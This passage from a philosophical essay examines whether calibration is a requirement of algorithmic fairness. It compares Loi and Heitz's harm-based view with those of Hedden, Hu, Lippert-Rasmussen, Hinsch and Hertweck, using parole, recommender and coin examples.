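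Hedden (2021) takes a similar position in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that may be necessary for a fair algorithm. He thinks labels need not have equal predictive value across groups, and he describes a fair algorithm whose positive predictions are right 75% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. He also allows that decision-makers may sometimes do best to use different risk thresholds for different groups. The judge case is therefore not a counterexample to his view.

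There is also a practical reason not to demand calibrated labels. A single threshold usually turns calibrated scores into uncalibrated labels, and avoiding this usually requires treating the groups differently. Canetti and colleagues (2018) show in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that, under some conditions on the scores, group-specific thresholds can equalise the predictive value of a positive label. Benger and Ligett also equalise the reoffending rate among people with the negative label, which can require random decisions for some people. A judge who wanted calibrated labels might therefore have to apply different rules to men and women.

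Loi and Heitz anticipate the objection in a footnote. They reply that a label is still a score, one with only two values, and that the label determines whether a prisoner goes free. The film viewer acts on the raw score. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) supports the first part of the reply, since it treats calibration as a generalisation of equal predictive value to scores with more than two values. The reply explains why Loi and Heitz look at labels, but it gives Hedden no reason to change his mind.

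A better variant, which they mention in passing, produces the same labels from a single threshold and an *uncalibrated* raw score. Suppose the system raises the score of every woman at 0.4 to 0.7, and the judge holds everyone who scores 0.7 or more. A score of 0.7 then means a 70% chance of reoffending for a man and 40% for a woman, so the raw score violates calibration even though every prisoner gets the same decision as before.

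The philosopher Robert Long (2020) treats the two procedures as effectively equivalent in *Fairness in machine learning*, although he uses the point to defend calibration. He argues that if a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and 60% for black ones, using it with one threshold would amount to setting a lower threshold for black defendants. But if the procedures are equivalent, someone who permits the different thresholds and objects to the inflated scores cannot point to any prisoner who fares worse under the inflated scores. They could object that the system misleads the judge, but the worse-off clause concerns who ends up worse off, so this objection makes no difference under it.

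### Women who score 0.4

A different objection is harder to answer. The judge holds all 250 women who score 0.4, 150 of whom would not have reoffended, but releases all 350 men with the same score.

Long argues that this is a consequence of equalising false positive rates. His example is a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall, whose organisers estimate height from stride length. Men are taller on average, so to equalise the false positive rates the organisers must exclude some women while letting in men who are just as likely to be too tall.

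It is also hard to explain why a judge would want two thresholds. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that, if scores are calibrated in every group, the threshold that minimises losses is the same for each group and depends only on how bad each kind of error is. If the judge minimises losses by holding women at 0.4 and releasing men at 0.4, he must think that wrongly holding a woman is at most two-thirds as bad as wrongly releasing one, and that the ratio for men is at least two-thirds. Long allows that such differences can be justified, for instance if detention does more damage to one group. Loi and Heitz can't say this, since they count the same unit of harm for everyone.

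The judge's rule refers to sex, so these women fare worse than men with the same score because they are women. This is much clearer than in Bob's case. Whether the judge discriminates therefore depends entirely on the worse-off clause, which also covers harm to "some subgroup" of a group. Loi and Heitz leave those words out when they apply the clause to the judge, and ask only whether men or women are worse off on average. But they defended their conclusion in the film case by pointing out that bad scores would hurt *some* of the Bobs. If harm to some men is enough there, they need to explain why harm to some women is not enough here.

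Loi and Heitz could reply that not every subgroup can count. Otherwise almost any practice would be discriminatory, because the women whom a judge wrongly holds are always worse off than the men he releases. They could draw the line using fair equality of chances, which compares equally deserving people and treats everything else about them as luck. Luck is acceptable as long as it does not favour a socially salient group overall. Women who score 0.4 are not a socially salient group, and non-reoffending women and men go free at the same rate, 80%. This answer is coherent, but Lippert-Rasmussen's clause does not require the subgroup itself to be salient, so Loi and Heitz would be adding a restriction to the definition they set out to apply.

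The strength of the women's complaint also depends on which threshold the judge would otherwise apply to everyone. If he held everyone who scored 0.7 or more, he would wrongly hold only 10 women. Lowering the threshold for women would then wrongly hold another 150 and free no men. But if he held everyone who scored 0.4 or more, he would wrongly hold 310 men, 62% of the men who would not reoffend. Raising the threshold for men would then spare 210 of them without affecting the women.

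The case doesn't need different thresholds. They aren't always necessary to equalise false positive rates when base rates differ, although Long writes that they are the only way. Suppose all the women keep their scores, as do the 450 men whom the judge holds, but of the 550 men he releases, 490 now score 0.3 and 60 score 0.05. If the scores are calibrated, 150 of these 550 men would reoffend, as before. The judge can now hold everyone, man or woman, who scores 0.4 or more, and the totals in the second table stay the same. The error rates are equal, the label "high risk" is still right for 78% of the men and 47% of the women who receive it, and no woman can complain that a man with her score went free.

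This version is closer to Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee, which ignores the applicants' sex, and it supports the claim about labels better than Loi and Heitz's version does. But it works only with a particular distribution of scores. With most distributions, a judge who uses one threshold will wrongly hold a larger share of the non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. He can avoid that only by treating some men differently from women with the same score.

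## Rival views of calibration and the paper's reception

Few writers have taken up Loi and Heitz's argument. Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, counted 10 citations of *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* in a record indexed in January 2026. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, *Algorithmic Fairness*, does not list the paper. The omission is a little surprising because Loi and Heitz explain what they take fairness to require. According to the survey, scholars in the field rarely do this, which leaves "a hole at its very center".

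The philosopher Lily Hu (not the Hu of Hu and Wu) cites Loi and Heitz twice in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), once in a footnote among works that assess statistical criteria and again where she observes that Hedden, Long, and Loi and Heitz have different things in mind. Hedden writes about fairness to individuals in virtue of their group membership, Long about procedural fairness, and Loi and Heitz about non-discrimination, yet they answer one another as if they shared a topic. Hu does not discuss Loi and Heitz's argument, and none of the later works considered below replies to it at length. To see where the rivals disagree with Loi and Heitz, one has to apply the rivals' arguments to Bob and the judge.

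### Coins in two rooms

Loi and Heitz cite Hedden's earlier paper, *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, and agree with him that fairness does not always require equal error rates. Hedden imagines that everyone holds a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden considers this perfectly fair because the algorithm ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant fact, and because no other method could be expected to predict better.

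He then chooses coins for 20 people in each room and supposes that they land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| "Heads" is right for | 75% | 60% |
| "Tails" is right for | 87.5% | 60% |

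Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this algorithm violates ten of them. It does so because the coins in room A have chances further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. The impossibility theorems do not explain the violations, since the base rates are equal. The algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups, because a score of *x* goes with a chance of *x* in both rooms.

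Calibration's survival of one example is weak support for thinking that fairness requires it, but Hedden offers a separate reason to think it might be necessary. If the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups, relying on it seems to treat people differently because of their group. He adds in a footnote that this reason may support only the between-group condition, the one Loi and Heitz discuss.

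Hedden can therefore agree with them about Bob without calculating what Bob loses. But he also argues that harm cannot make any of the ten criteria he rejects necessary for fairness, because whether a violation hurts anyone depends on what people gain or lose from the predictions. The same is true of calibration, since the film case shows that some miscalibrated scores do not harm their users. Hedden therefore has to defend calibration by appealing to different treatment, while Loi and Heitz appeal to harm.

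Applying their method to his rooms shows the difference. Suppose "heads" means reoffending and a judge detains everyone the algorithm predicts to be a heads person. The judge wrongly detains 30% of the non-reoffenders in room A and 40% of those in room B, so room B is worse off. This is not discrimination in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, because the rooms are not socially salient groups and nobody fares worse because of their room. If one room held men and the other women, only the second reason would remain. Loi and Heitz themselves weaken that reason by reading "because" broadly enough to cover indirect discrimination against Bob.

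Hedden also sees a practical difficulty that bears on Bob. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B had one with a 0.3 chance, calibrated scores would have to depend on the room. Similarly, a recommender might have to use sex to calibrate its scores for men. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration.

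### What a score of 8 means

Defenders of calibration often argue that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, eight groups of equal size all receive a risk score of 8, but the share of people with the predicted outcome varies by group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
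| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 92.5% | 67.5% |

The average is 80% for Black people, for white people, and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with an 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we class her by race alone or age alone, 67.5% if we class her by sex alone, and 70% if we use all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Knowing that scores are calibrated by race is not enough to interpret Emily's score, unless race is the right class for her.

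Calibrating for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong are themselves a group. Hu points out that anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up the probability directly and would not need the assurance that calibration offers. She notes that all this applies equally to the weaker, between-group condition.

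Her objection only partly applies to the recommender case, because Loi and Heitz argue from benefits and the worse-off clause is explicitly about groups. Suppose the table describes films scored 0.8, and each viewer could instead read the good book, worth 0.5. They all watch, expecting a benefit of 0.6. Women get 0.35 on average and would have done better to read, while men get 0.85. Black and white viewers both average 0.6. So the scores leave women worse off than the book would, but they don't leave either racial group worse off. One can establish this without deciding which class gives Emily's true probability.

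The clauses about individuals cause more trouble. The 35-year-old Black women in the table get exactly the 0.6 they expected, so they lose nothing by trusting the scores, even though the scores are miscalibrated for women. Loi and Heitz avoid this complication by assuming that the system treats all men as it treats Bob. Hu also doubts that any statistic can show that someone fares badly *because* of their sex. An algorithm combines many features and does not first classify a person as a woman and then treat her accordingly. Members of a group may get bad predictions because the group is rare in the data, but one learns this from facts about the data, not from the calibration figures.

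The problem also returns with the words "or some subgroup of it". Among the 20-year-olds, Black women get a score of 0.2 from these films and white women 0.4. Among the 35-year-olds, white women get 0.2 and Black women 0.6. Scores calibrated by race can therefore leave a subgroup of each race worse off than its counterpart. If every such subgroup counts, Loi and Heitz need calibration in smaller and smaller groups, which is Hu's point.

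The parole case is more open to objection. Loi and Heitz compare the expected harm to non-reoffending men and women, which is 20% for each sex in the example above. But once a woman in that example has a score, the threshold determines whether she is detained, so her chance of detention is not 20%. Loi can hardly dispute this, since Hu credits him and Clinton Castro with forcefully making the point that equal rates across populations do not give individuals equal chances.

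Philosophers also disagree about whether such averages matter morally. Hu discusses a case from Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, in which an insurer gives drivers with good credit a risk score of 5% and drivers with bad credit 10%. Young drivers have an accident rate of 3.75% whatever their credit. Old drivers have a rate of 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. The scores are not calibrated by age, but if the four groups are equally large, old and young drivers have the same average score and the same average accident rate. Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both. His case challenges calibration more directly than Loi and Heitz's example of the judge, because it concerns raw scores.

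Hu is not persuaded. In her example, an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more accident-prone young driver, and it is little consolation to the old driver that old drivers with bad credit gain. Women who score 0.4 could make the same complaint to Loi and Heitz's judge. Hu allows that her argument may not move people who care about fairness to groups, and Loi and Heitz's definition commits them to caring about groups.

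### An audit of the judge

Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition of discrimination Loi and Heitz borrow, also denies that fairness requires calibration. He presented his argument in Zurich on 9 June 2022, twelve days before the conference in Seoul opened, so the two arguments seem to have developed in parallel. The version he published as a book chapter does not cite their paper.

Lippert-Rasmussen starts from three claims that cannot all be true: miscalibration is not unfair bias in hiring, hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect, and miscalibration is unfair in sentencing. He proposes to reject the third. He supports the first with the hiring committee described earlier, which is equally accurate about men and women although fewer of the women are qualified. Suppose the committee started giving every man five extra points. Being judged qualified could still be stronger evidence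 for a man than for a woman, so on the calibration view men could still complain of bias against them even though the rule favours them, which is hard to believe.

Lippert-Rasmussen also applies one of Long's arguments to miscalibration. Long says that a black defendant has no procedural complaint about unequal false positive rates, because a white defendant with the same record would have received the same score. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man has no complaint about miscalibration either, because the committee would still have had a 10% chance of mistakenly approving him if he had been an unqualified woman.

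In the 2024 article, Lippert-Rasmussen says he is defending only miscalibration that results from different base rates. Bob and Ann each like half of all films, so this defence does not cover Bob's scores, and Lippert-Rasmussen can agree with Loi and Heitz that Bob has a complaint. The defence does seem to cover the judge's labels. Since the judge's error rates are the same for men and women, the base rates fully account for the difference in how often his labels are right.

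But the hiring argument relies on audit studies. The committee would pass an audit, but the judge with two thresholds would fail, since he treats a man and a woman with identical files differently if they score 0.4. A judge who applies a single threshold to everyone would pass, which is another reason to prefer that version of the case. Yet Lippert-Rasmussen is open in principle to procedures like the two-threshold judge's, such as requiring more signs of risk before a black defendant gets a high score. It is not obvious how this fits with his reliance on audits, which would detect that difference too.

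### One test for every use?

Wilfried Hinsch, a philosopher in Cologne, is the most direct opponent of letting the fairness measure depend on how predictions are used, although he does not cite Loi and Heitz. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) holds that a procedure treats people equally only if its predictive values are the same in every demographic group. He used to think the shares of positives and negatives correctly recognised were an appropriate index of fairness, but now says this was a mistake.

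His argument is about each person's risk of suffering from a false positive. The false positive rate describes only people who lack the outcome, and nobody who already knew who they were would need a prediction. For a person whose outcome is unknown, the risk is

(1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

This is the formula that Loi and Heitz adopted in their June version for average harm across a whole group. Hinsch mentions it only to set it aside, because it ignores the label that the person has received. He appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that an estimate of probability should use all the available evidence. Among people labelled high-risk, the label is wrong for 22% of the men and 53% of the women. On Hinsch's view the judge therefore discriminates against women. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as the share of positive labels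 that are wrong. That is actually Hinsch's preferred quantity, and the slip hides the whole disagreement.)

Bob's system also fails Hinsch's test, because with the inflated scores Bob likes 65% of the films he watches, while Ann likes 75% of hers. So Hinsch disagrees with Loi and Heitz only about the judge.

Carnap's principle does not settle that difference, because it is a rule for estimating probabilities about a particular person, while the worse-off clause concerns what a practice does to people overall, including their chance of getting the label. The principle does explain why a judge should trust a high-risk label less when it belongs to a woman. But in the parole case, the judge using calibrated labels wrongly holds a larger share of men than of women, and those labels would still pass Hinsch's test for the high-risk label.

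Hinsch would not ignore the gap in error rates, however. He treats it as a question of distributive justice, which he separates from the fairness of a procedure. To that extent, he and Loi and Heitz classify the same fact differently. Yet Hinsch also thinks that a single employer who rejects women does not commit the specific wrong of discrimination, because the women can find work elsewhere. In his view, the wrong comes partly from the cumulative effect of many such decisions. This is close to the worse-off clause, and it makes it harder for him to deny that the cumulative effect of wrongful detentions bears on whether the judge discriminates.

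Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows more than the label shows, because he knows that he is not carrying a bomb. For him, the false positive rate is the relevant risk. Hinsch replies that security staff cannot always act on what passengers know about themselves, and that a loan applicant may be no better than the bank at predicting repayment. A prisoner's position is somewhere between these. He may know his intentions better than the judge does, but they are an unreliable guide to whether he will reoffend.

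Hedden's coins are a harder case for Hinsch. The prediction "heads" is right for 75% of the people who get it in room A and 60% in room B, so the algorithm fails his test. No coin in room B has more than a 0.6 chance of landing heads, so unless the algorithm never predicts heads there, the figures can be equalised only by making the predictions for room A worse. It would have to predict heads for about four people in room A whose coins land heads one time in eight. It is hard to see how this would treat anyone more fairly.

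Hinsch's other argument is political. If both measures are legitimate, he expects developers to go "fairness shopping" by picking whichever suits their business, for example when they certify their own products under the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the context of an application could determine which measure is right.

Loi and Heitz require developers to specify who is harmed and by how much, and then calculate, so developers cannot freely choose a fairness measure. But the result depends heavily on those inputs. In the parole case, the same judge leaves men worse off once every detention counts as a harm. A developer could therefore choose a model of harm that gives the result they want, though regulators and defendants could at least dispute that model as a claim about people's lives. Hinsch's test also leaves some choices open, because he allows a range of tolerable differences between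 groups, and someone has to set it.

### Predictions from other people's data

Loi and Heitz returned to Hedden's argument in a paper with Eleonora Viganò and Corinna Hertweck. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises their reply. They accept his conclusion about the coins but deny that it applies to most machine learning. One can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can do this with a person, so a model has to predict what one person will do from data about many others. They argue that the criteria Hedden rejects could still be necessary for such predictions to be fair.

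This is close to Hu's problem. People, unlike coins, have no label that gives their chances without any choice of reference class. Predicting someone's behaviour from other people's may also fail to treat them as an individual. Hertweck and her co-authors answer that other duties, such as preventing a greater harm, can override the principle of treating people as individuals, but that the predictions must then be fair.

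Hedden can still respond to this reply, because he has a second version of the example without coins. He takes any algorithm that predicts something like reoffending or loan default from people's features, supposes that each score equals the person's real probability, and assigns the people to the two rooms at random. The ten criteria can fail here too, and the algorithm still seems fair to people in both rooms. The example is unrealistic, because a model trained on other people's data will rarely get each person's probability right. But this doesn't show that equal error rates, or any other criterion on the list, are necessary when the probabilities are wrong, and Hertweck claims only that they could be.

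The distinction also doesn't help to choose between calibration and equal error rates. The film recommender and the parole tool would both normally learn from many people's data, yet Loi and Heitz want different measures for them. In the 2022 paper, they point instead to who uses the score and whether it is raw or coarse. Both features differ between Bob's case and the judge's, so comparing the cases cannot show which one matters.

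In the motor-racing example from Loi and colleagues, fairness requires calibrated labels. The label is coarse, but the driver decides whether to race. This suggests that who makes the decision matters more than whether the score is coarse, although the example depends on an unusual moral premise. Hertweck says that how to find the right criterion for a given context is "still an open question".
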